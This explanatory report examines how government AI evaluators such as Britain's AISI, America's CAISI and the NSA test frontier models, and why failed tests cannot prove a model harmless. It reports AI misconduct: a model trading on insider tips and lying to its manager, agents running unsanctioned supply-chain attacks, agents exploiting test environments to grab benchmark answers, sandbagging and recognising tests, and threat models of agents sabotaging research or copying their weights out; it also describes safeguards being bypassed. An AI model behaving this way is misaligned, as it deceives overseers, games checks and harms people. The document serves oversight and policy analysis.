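# Can government evaluators detect dangerous AI before release, and what should regulation do if they miss something?

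## What government evaluators do and what it means to miss a risk

Government evaluators examine advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour, often before the companies that built them release them to the public. The systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to produce text, computer code and, with additional software, actions on a computer. Evaluators look for large-scale dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The practice dates from late 2023, when the British government hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and set up the first state institute to evaluate AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten other countries.

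### The evaluators

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. By February 2024 it had about two dozen researchers, according to its statement of its approach to evaluations (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It took its present name on 14 February 2025, along with what it describes as a clearer and more focused remit. Its entry on the government website places it in the Cabinet Office, but its *About* page places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI can only advise and has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note.

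The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary recast it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI, but CAISI is still the familiar name. Its mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial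 Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. An executive at the security firm Black Duck told CPO Magazine of other agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

CAISI is small and in some disarray. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The story also reports that CAISI has no permanent leader, that it no longer publishes its research, and that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. "No longer publishes" may be slightly too strong, since NIST has put out guidance on incident readiness under the center's new name, though that is guidance rather than test results. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials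 to move to White House* relayed a report that three of CAISI's senior officials would move there.

The National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals-intelligence service, entered the field in June 2026 through Executive Order 14409. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the agency's director uses a classified benchmark of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer access for up to 30 days before they show the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that a company can decline to hand over a model but can't opt out of the benchmarking, and that the NSA need not tell it the result. A refusal presumably still limits the agency, since it can hardly benchmark an unreleased model it hasn't been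 given. The details of the arrangement are hard to know. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published the voluntary framework it finalised in August.

The European Commission's AI Office, which dates from 2024, is a different sort of body. It supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and the Act puts the routine work of testing the riskiest of them on the developers themselves. The office's first job is therefore to check what companies submit. Since August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model through the office or through outside experts, and impose fines, with power in the last resort to restrict a model on the European market. None of the other three bodies can compel a company to open a model to inspection. (The US government has levers outside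 CAISI and the NSA: the Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.)

### One evaluation from start to finish

AISI described its procedure in some detail during its first year, and the description is a useful guide to what any government evaluator has to do.

Evaluators start by choosing a model. AISI said in 2024 that it lacked the capacity to evaluate everything companies released, so it picked models by their estimated risk, based on factors such as the computing power used in training and how accessible the model would be. It evaluated 16 models in its first year, according to the AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*.

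Next the developer grants access, and the kind of access determines what testers can learn. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, so a tester who asks how to make a nerve agent and gets a refusal learns that the model refuses, but not whether it knows the answer. For this reason the AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, asks for a "helpful only" version, one without the training to refuse, alongside the version that customers will get. AISI also wants to be able to switch off the safeguards, train the model further, and talk to the company's own testers, and it wants guarantees that the company won't log the tests.

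Evaluators then run the tests, usually with a launch date approaching. To cope with the time pressure, AISI piloted a scheme with three tiers. The first is a light round of automated tests, which takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If it turns up something worrying or surprising, staff spend another week or two testing the model by hand. If there is a significant jump in ability, or the manual tests find something worrying, specialists probe the model for several weeks. Researchers sometimes also run a human uplift study, comparing how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. Much of the manual work is elicitation, which means trying to get a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time. To save time, AISI writes its plans and draft reports before it starts working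 with the model.

Testing can itself create risks. AISI warned in that first year that an evaluator might produce a more dangerous system than the one it had received. The AI Security Institute has since published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer with little supervision) during a routine cyber evaluation. On 1 October 2026, it described changes to the security of its tests and the work that remained.

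Evaluators then have to interpret the results. A score of 40% on a set of hacking exercises, for example, is hard to judge without a comparison. AISI compares models with people, either experts or novices depending on the danger, and with other leading models. It then tries to link the score to a path to harm by asking which step of a real attack the ability would make easier, and for whom. AISI also wanted to set capability thresholds in advance, meaning levels of ability that would trigger some precaution, but it called this a longer-term goal. Britain as a whole has not settled what risks are acceptable either. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the definition of harms and acceptable risks first among ten gaps in British safeguards.

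In Britain, AISI then gives the developer feedback, with no warranty that it is accurate, and the developer decides whether to release the model, hold it back or strengthen its safeguards. The Commons committee wants to change this. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would have the power to delay or prohibit deployment.

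Testing still matters after release because models change. Companies connect their models to the web or let customers train them further, and outsiders write software that makes them more capable. AISI named all of these as points at which to test again. It already tested some models after release, but it said "a more sophisticated approach" would retest at every such point, which suggests that it did not do so routinely in its first year.

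### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone is trying to make it succeed. AISI often uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which testers hide a "flag" in a target computer system and the model has to find it. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the flag or doesn't.

A behaviour test, also called a propensity evaluation, examines what a model tends to do when nobody asks it to do something harmful. For the 2023 summit, a private research group, Apollo Research, put a language model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio. It told the model that insider trading is illegal and that the company was in trouble, then had a "colleague" pass it a tip about a coming merger. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time, and frequently lied when its "manager" asked whether it had inside information. The AI Safety Institute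 (AISI) reported the demonstration but cautioned that one simulated example doesn't show how likely such conduct is in real use. AISI now runs such tests itself. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (which reach a victim through software or suppliers the victim trusts) in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

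Evaluators use safeguard tests to check whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop misuse. Before the same summit, AISI and the company Faculty AI tried to get round the safeguards of models then in use. Basic prompting broke them immediately. More elaborate methods took a couple of hours, and fairly unskilled people could use them. In some cases the safeguards never triggered.

A good result on one of these tests doesn't make the others unnecessary. Sound safeguards may keep a criminal from using a model's hacking skill, but they don't guarantee that the model won't use that skill unprompted.

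### What AISI claims for its tests

AISI's 2024 statement says its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety" and do not aim to designate any system "safe". It also says that AISI is not a regulator, that it provides a secondary check, and that it isn't responsible for the release decisions of the companies whose models it tests. *Early lessons* judged the science too young for independent evaluation to work as certification. It said evaluation could instead check companies' claims, help companies fix weak safeguards, improve the science and keep the government informed about coming developments.

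Those documents are old for a field that moves so quickly, and AISI has more money and experience now. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release work with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. But its stated purpose has not moved towards certification. According to the government website, its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks, and to develop and test mitigations. When the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, spoke about AI risk late in 2026, 10 Downing Street's release, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, offered companies AISI's expertise to support them with independent evaluation, which is far short of licensing. AISI does test many of the most powerful models before release, but news reports tend to say simply that it tests them, which readers can easily mistake for an assurance that AISI has declined to give.

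### Four ways to miss a risk

A false negative is a test result, or a decision based on it, that treats a dangerous model as acceptable. For example, a model might be able to talk a novice through a difficult step in growing a pathogen, but the testers' prompts never bring this out, and the company releases the model because of its low score. A false positive is a result or decision that treats an acceptable model as dangerous. This can happen when a model is tuned on the same tasks later used to test it, which makes it look more able than it is. AISI guards against this. False positives also do harm, since they can keep a useful tool from people who need it, including those who defend computer networks. Counting either kind of error requires a line between dangerous and acceptable models, which Britain hasn't drawn, as the Commons committee complained.

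When a danger does get through, people will say that the evaluators missed it. That can mean four rather different things.

Evaluators may miss a risk because nobody tested the model that was released. The developer may have declined, the evaluator may have had no staff to spare, or the tested version may not have been the one customers ended up using. The Congressional Research Service sees this gap in the American order, which leaves participation to developers. AISI acknowledged a similar gap when it wrote that choosing models by training compute could miss others that pose a risk.

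Evaluators can also have access to a model and miss a risk because it isn't on their list. The NSA's benchmark covers cyber abilities, so it would not flag a model for excelling at chemistry. Lists also change for political reasons. In 2024 AISI was measuring class bias in career advice. One model suggested diplomacy to a teenager with affluent parents 93% of the time, and to the same teenager with less affluent parents 13% of the time. A year later, when the government announced the institute's new name, it said bias would no longer be a focus. Even when a risk is on the list, evaluators can miss part of it. AISI found that a model's performance varies greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

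Scientists worry most about a test that targets the right ability but fails to detect it in a model that has it. The testers may not have tried hard enough. AISI wrote in its first year that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out the most that a determined user might get from a model. The model may also have recognised the test and behaved differently, or performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Tiered testing adds another risk, because a false negative in the quick automated round means that the slower, better tests never happen. AISI listed this as an open question. More sensitive tests would help with these problems, but not with models that evaluators never see.

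Finally, evaluators can detect a danger and nobody acts on it. AISI can tell a company that its model is dangerous, but the company decides what to do. The Commons committee lists the absence of a "power to stop" as a separate gap from the lack of access. In the United States, the finding may not reach the developers who could act on it, because the NSA shares its classified assessments with them only "as appropriate".

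## Which models and which risks are tested

Neither the United States nor Britain requires developers to give new models to government testers. Companies submit them voluntarily, and can withhold some models or provide only a restricted version.

### The American agreements

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Together with its renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, these let it test unreleased models from five large developers, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

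The figure of 40 is hard to interpret because the agreements cover models after release as well as before, and CAISI didn't say how many different models it had tested or what it had found. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was also unclear what standards CAISI would apply. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed the section of its website on the three new agreements that same month, without explanation, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

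The five developers make up a large part of the American industry, but some, such as Meta, aren't included. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, anyone can download and run it. Evaluators need no agreement to test these open-weight models, but by then everyone else has them too. The AI Security Institute tested two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a hacking skill that evaluators find in a closed model in spring could be freely available by autumn, whatever the closed model's developer decides.

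### The classified benchmark

Executive Order 14409 opened another route to government testing in June 2026, for cyber abilities only. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a developer may voluntarily offer the government up to 30 days' access to a model. It may also ask whether a model in development would count as a covered frontier model, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, that get the model first.

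An earlier draft of the order set a 90-day window, and President Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign it. His adviser David Sacks called the shorter window "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their launches, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The Congressional Research Service said the review might be too short to identify the risks. Judging by the several weeks AISI allowed for its deepest tier of testing, 30 days is enough for one serious round, but it leaves little time to retest after the developer fixes something.

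*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an official as saying that the White House had completed the framework by its deadline at the start of August and that talks on next steps were under way. Since the framework is unpublished, outsiders have to work from the order, which doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities". The definition will apparently come from the classified benchmark. The order also sets no deadline for an answer, and WSGR Data Advisor notes that a developer who disagrees with the NSA's decision has little means of challenging it.

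That decision matters a great deal because officials have no reason to ask for a 30-day review of a model that falls below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is completing a simulated attack in half of all attempts, and the NSA's testers get a new model to do it three times in ten. (These numbers are invented because the real threshold is secret.) The model would not be designated. If criminals with better tools and more patience could get it to succeed seven times in ten, the decision not to designate it would be a false negative, and officials would have no reason to ask for the longer review that might have exposed the mistake. The same thing could happen if the NSA benchmarked an early version and the developer kept training it.

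Wrongly classifying a model as covered also does harm. WSGR Data Advisor describes a covered model as a strong candidate for export controls, so a developer has some reason to hope for a low score. It may also have some reason not to ask whether an unreleased model is covered.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside the process can catch an error. Liu would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres don't depend on developers for money and already have secure facilities. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that outside assessment would take extra time and resources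 but thinks this is manageable.

The objection is reasonable, and a second set of experts would probably find some faults in the benchmark. But these centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be independent of the companies but less independent of the NSA, whose errors they would be looking for. They also couldn't assess a model that nobody had submitted.

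### Britain's access

AISI relies on the goodwill of developers, and in September 2026 it became clear that it also needs the American government's. On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Anthropic told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had access.

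Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them, because it wanted to secure American systems first (CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the request to apply to those models.

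A senior American official described the request as the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. That seems to conflict with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before release, unless American reviewers had gone first. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't name all of them. He also said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

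Even if American officials only want to go first, British testers lose time. If a company gives the Americans their 30 days and then launches on schedule, AISI may not be able to start testing until the model is released to customers.

### What testers need to see

A company can give evaluators access to a model and still withhold much of what matters. CAISI says that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they sometimes don't. According to its *Incident Report*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for cyber misuse with some safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet. If the filters stay on, refusals can hide an ability that becomes dangerous once someone bypasses the filters. But evaluators can't measure how well safeguards work by testing a model without them.

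Reasoning text is the working that many current models write out before they answer or act. Developers don't always show it in full. Without it, a tester can see that a model failed to break into a system but not why. The model may have tried a poor approach, run out of time or held back on purpose. It may also have written that the task looked like a test. The text isn't a complete or wholly reliable record of how a model reaches its answer, but it gives testers more evidence than the answer alone.

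Evaluators who have a model's weights can run it on their own computers, train it further to bring out abilities that prompts don't reach, and examine its internal calculations. Evaluators who use the model through the developer's servers can do only what the developer permits, and the developer may be able to watch them unless it promises not to. Developers have decent reasons for refusing to hand over weights. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could make them a target for attackers. Executive Order 14409 accordingly makes access conditional on protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against misuse by insiders.

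Evaluators also need to know which version of a model they are testing. AISI first reviewed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that AISI's May 2026 report showed a substantial gap between that version and the final one. An evaluator who had tested only the early version would have underestimated the final one. The same month, AISI reported tests on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks used to measure whether a model can carry out an attack. The model completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts. It completed "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

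Testers often want a version of a model that customers will never get. When AISI disclosed in August that agents had misbehaved during a test in July, Narayan told The Indian Express that the public couldn't use the versions involved. Someone then has to work out how far the results apply to the version the public uses.

### Money, staff and a two-month pause

CAISI has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press gives a funding ratio of eight to one, which seems to leave out the loan. One bill in Congress would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, and a separate draft would authorise $100 million.

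CAISI has some well-regarded researchers, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI, but it has had more trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This comparison may understate CAISI's work, since it can do some of its testing in classified settings and companies choose what to publish, but it is one of the few public signs of what each body contributes.

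The AI Security Institute (AISI) has the larger staff, but in August 2026 it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, some of its most important tests, after AI agents under test acted against real people. It then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 October 2026 it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it had finished the first phase of this work and could resume "most evaluation activity", which suggests that some tests had yet to restart. Anthropic also paused outside cyber testing of its unreleased models for several weeks that summer and announced on 31 August that the testing had resumed, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking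 incidents*.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, during AISI's pause. AISI had already tested the model, as the Cabinet Office and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, both said. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes one of these tests, in which Astra created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. The test touched no real systems, and AISI ran it on a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that detect hacking requests, switched off.

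So AISI could run closed simulations on Astra with at least some of the safeguards off. It presumably couldn't run its highest-risk cyber evaluations, unless it made an exception it hasn't announced. It is less clear what else it ran, or whether it had Astra's reasoning text or weights. Being limited to simulations would matter because they leave some things unmeasured. AISI said in May that its cyber results don't show how models would perform against defended company systems. AISI did test Astra before release, but the tests were probably narrower than the ones it would have run in July.

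### Danger before release

Government testing mostly happens shortly before a company releases a model. METR, a nonprofit research group that measures AI abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that this is too late for some dangers. According to METR, crash-testing a car before it goes on sale makes sense because the main danger is to the people who will use it, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company that built it.

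METR gives three ways a model could cause harm before release. Thieves could steal the weights. Employees could misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons. AI agents working inside the company could also pursue goals that nobody gave them, sabotaging research or copying their own weights to outside computers, and METR thinks this could begin as early as training. A test just before release cannot prevent misuse or misbehaviour that has already happened. The risk of theft is particularly hard to end, because a company can stop its customers and staff from using a model, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist.

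METR still thinks testing before release is probably necessary. It also wants companies to test models for dangerous abilities before using them widely in-house, and to forecast a model's abilities before training it. Its other recommendations are better security, monitoring of internal use, more disclosure about unreleased models and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

The events of July 2026 support at least part of this. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI disclosed that two experimental agents, one running on a model it hadn't named, had exploited weaknesses in their test environment and taken benchmark answers from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This happened during OpenAI's internal testing, so a government test scheduled just before launch would have come too late to prevent it.

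The earlier evaluators test a model, however, the more it will change afterwards and the more often they will have to retest it. That would be a heavy load for a body of CAISI's size. CAISI has already evaluated unreleased models, and the executive order lets a developer ask about one that is still in development. In October 2026, AISI published technical guidance on gaps that appear during training and evaluation (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). None of this requires a company to show anyone a model that it uses only in-house.

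### Which dangers the tests cover

Evaluators can find only the kinds of danger that their tests address. To measure what public tests cover, *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared widely used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks, with the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. The code lists 13 capabilities and 9 propensities that developers should consider when they assess the most serious risks. The comparison matters most for the European Commission's AI Office, because its routine work is to check evidence that developers submit.

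The researchers searched the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google for the benchmarks these companies reported. They chose five of those benchmarks and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions, for a total of 194,955 questions. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities each one tested. The researchers then tried three language models on the same sample and used the one that agreed best with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

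It found no questions on three capabilities central to fears about losing control of AI: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and carrying out AI research. There were 5 questions on autonomy, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and 31 on offensive hacking. By contrast, more than 100,000 questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, although many were included only because the method counts a wrong answer to a factual question as an invention. When the researchers grouped the labels by type of risk, loss of control accounted for 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total, and 813 of those carried the label for misalignment with human intent. Most of the 813 were questions about ethical theory from philosophy exams.

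The zeros are open to some doubt, because Gemini missed about a quarter of the capability labels that experts applied to the sample. The sample also can't show how well Gemini recognises questions about self-replication, because 597 questions from this collection would probably include none. Prandi and colleagues argue that the gaps are too large for labelling errors to explain. They are probably right, since a multiple-choice exam is unlikely to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

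The study's choice of benchmarks is a bigger weakness. Prandi and colleagues list tests from SecureBio but leave them out of their six benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic had also reported using those tests, so the figure of 17 understates how much the two companies tested for biological danger. The study also omits coding benchmarks, some of which are arguably relevant to a model's ability to do AI research.

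The study covers only public benchmarks, not the test suites that government evaluators use. AISI runs simulated network attacks and tests of unsanctioned behaviour, and it has carried out large experiments on how AI models persuade people. The public benchmarks have little or nothing in these areas, so the study's zeros don't apply to AISI's tests. The study supports a narrower conclusion, that a developer who sent the AI Office only scores from these six benchmarks would have told it almost nothing about loss of control. Prandi and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for a wider range of evidence, including attempts by experts to make a model misbehave and monitoring of models in use.

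Outsiders can't easily do the same count for the American government's tests, because the NSA's benchmark is classified and CAISI no longer publishes its assessments. AISI publishes more, and its results show that a suite can cover the right subject and still be too easy. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite, even though AISI had capped the amount of text they could process per task. AISI said that without the cap, success rates would have been too high to estimate how long a task the models could handle.

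## Why a failed attempt does not prove that a model is harmless

Completing a test task shows that a model can do it, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not bring it out. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reports an example of the second case. AISI gave GPT-5.5 six hacking tasks that would each take an expert an estimated eight hours or more. It capped the model at 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes). GPT-5.5 solved five of the tasks every time but was less reliable on the sixth. When AISI removed the cap, the same model solved the sixth on every attempt too.

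### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can give regulators a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but not an upper bound. When a model succeeds at a task, regulators know that precautions must cover at least that capability. A failure doesn't rule the capability out, because testers have no principled way of knowing whether they have drawn out everything the model can do. More training, better software or a new way of using the model could turn the failure into a success.

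Barnett and Thiergart's main example, now an old one, is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark. A project called Naptime then built better software around the same model, which raised the figure to 71% with one attempt and 100% with several. Barnett and Thiergart add that models can learn from material they read while working. A model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task might therefore learn what it lacks during an attack.

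Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about assessing misuse, because evaluators only have to find what an attacker could find, not everything a model can do. Evaluators can also have advantages over attackers, such as access to a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. These advantages largely disappear if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a hostile state, whose abilities are hard to estimate. An AI system acting on its own is even harder to assess, because it might use abilities that no human tester had found, or hold back during the test.

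They also doubt that testing a current model can show that a future one is safe. Developers hope that a weaker "precursor" ability will appear before the dangerous one and give them time to prepare. But the dangerous ability might follow before the next test, or both might appear at once.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that no number of failed attempts logically rules out a later success. But that is true of any search that finds nothing, and people still act sensibly on searches. A regulator mostly needs to know whether those who will have access to the model could plausibly get the dangerous ability out of it. Failed attempts range from good evidence on that question to nearly worthless, depending on what the testers left out and how much it could have added to the model's performance.

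### What testers leave out

A model may fail a test because of the prompts and tools it was given. Testers usually run a model inside a scaffold, software that lets it use tools, keep track of its work and act in steps. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) says that a capability claim that doesn't explain how testers tried to elicit the capability "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

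Apollo Research has observed that models which fail with no tools or scaffold often succeed when testers set them up better. It is less clear how much this matters for the newest models. AISI says that the simple scaffold in its narrow cyber suite understates what these models can do, but it doesn't give a separate figure for the scaffold's effect.

The evidence on computing budgets is better. In an AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks with budgets far above the usual ones. When a model's record of its work grew too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half the attempts they learned after each submission whether it was right. On four of the benchmarks, the researchers counted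 a task as solved if any submission was correct.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget (tokens) | Gain from enlarged budget (points) | Gain from repeated submissions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
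| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The last two columns overlap, so they can't be added together. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and the average gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam have wide margins of error. The small gains on the two software benchmarks are unsurprising, because testers already give models large budgets on them.

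For hacking, McFadyen and colleagues used results that AISI had already collected. They counted a model as still improving if its score was rising by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. By that measure, all ten models they examined on capture-the-flag exercises were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, and three of five were still improving at the limit of 100 million on The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network. For those models, the tests ended before extra computing stopped helping.

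Newer models also tend to make better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. An evaluator who holds the budget fixed to keep scores comparable from year to year will probably underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

How far these gains carry over to real misuse depends partly on whether the user can recognise a correct answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when models learned whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when they didn't. A hacker gets this feedback from the attempt itself, which either works or doesn't. Someone following a model's instructions in a laboratory may not find out for weeks which of five answers was correct. Giving credit for any correct submission is therefore fair for many hacking tasks but may be too generous for biology. When McFadyen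 and colleagues counted only the first or last answer from models that got no feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

Extra training can also expose an ability, though the recent evidence for this is indirect. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, presumably the product of further training by Anthropic, did much better on AISI's cyber ranges than the earlier one. That shows how much a model can improve during development, but not how much an evaluator or a thief could add by training it on hacking. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such training also has limits, since nobody can train a model on examples of an attack that hasn't been invented yet.

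Outsiders often can't tell how hard testers tried to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on whether these efforts match those of likely attackers. One company scored 75% on this criterion. The company promised in its framework to use extra training, combinations of several AI agents and whatever tools worked best, with resources scaled to those of the attackers it expected. The reviewers still wanted to know what resources it assumed attackers had and how much computing power it used for the training. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a failed attempt followed an afternoon of training or a month.

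Many tests also leave the model to work alone, while a real attacker could stop it from repeating a mistake or do a step it can't manage. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, AISI said human steering could improve results on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, but didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. This omission matters most when a model fails, because a model that can't finish an attack by itself may still save a skilled criminal days of work.

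Finally, people may find better methods after release, because users can work with a model for as long as it stays available, while evaluators have only days or weeks. Naptime's work on GPT-4 Turbo, which was already on sale, is an old example of this. A developer that learns of a new method can retest a closed model, add safeguards or withdraw it, but it can't withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

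### The Last Ones

The cyber ranges run by the AI Security Institute (AISI) show how these omissions affect what a real test result means. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

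The model failed seven times at a task it could do, with the same budget of up to 100 million tokens each time. Its performance was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected more computing to improve it further. If AISI had made only two or three attempts, it might easily have seen no successes.

Mythos Preview also failed on Cooling Tower, the range with an industrial control system. AISI warned against concluding that the model couldn't attack industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. A month later, AISI reported that the newer version had completed the whole range.

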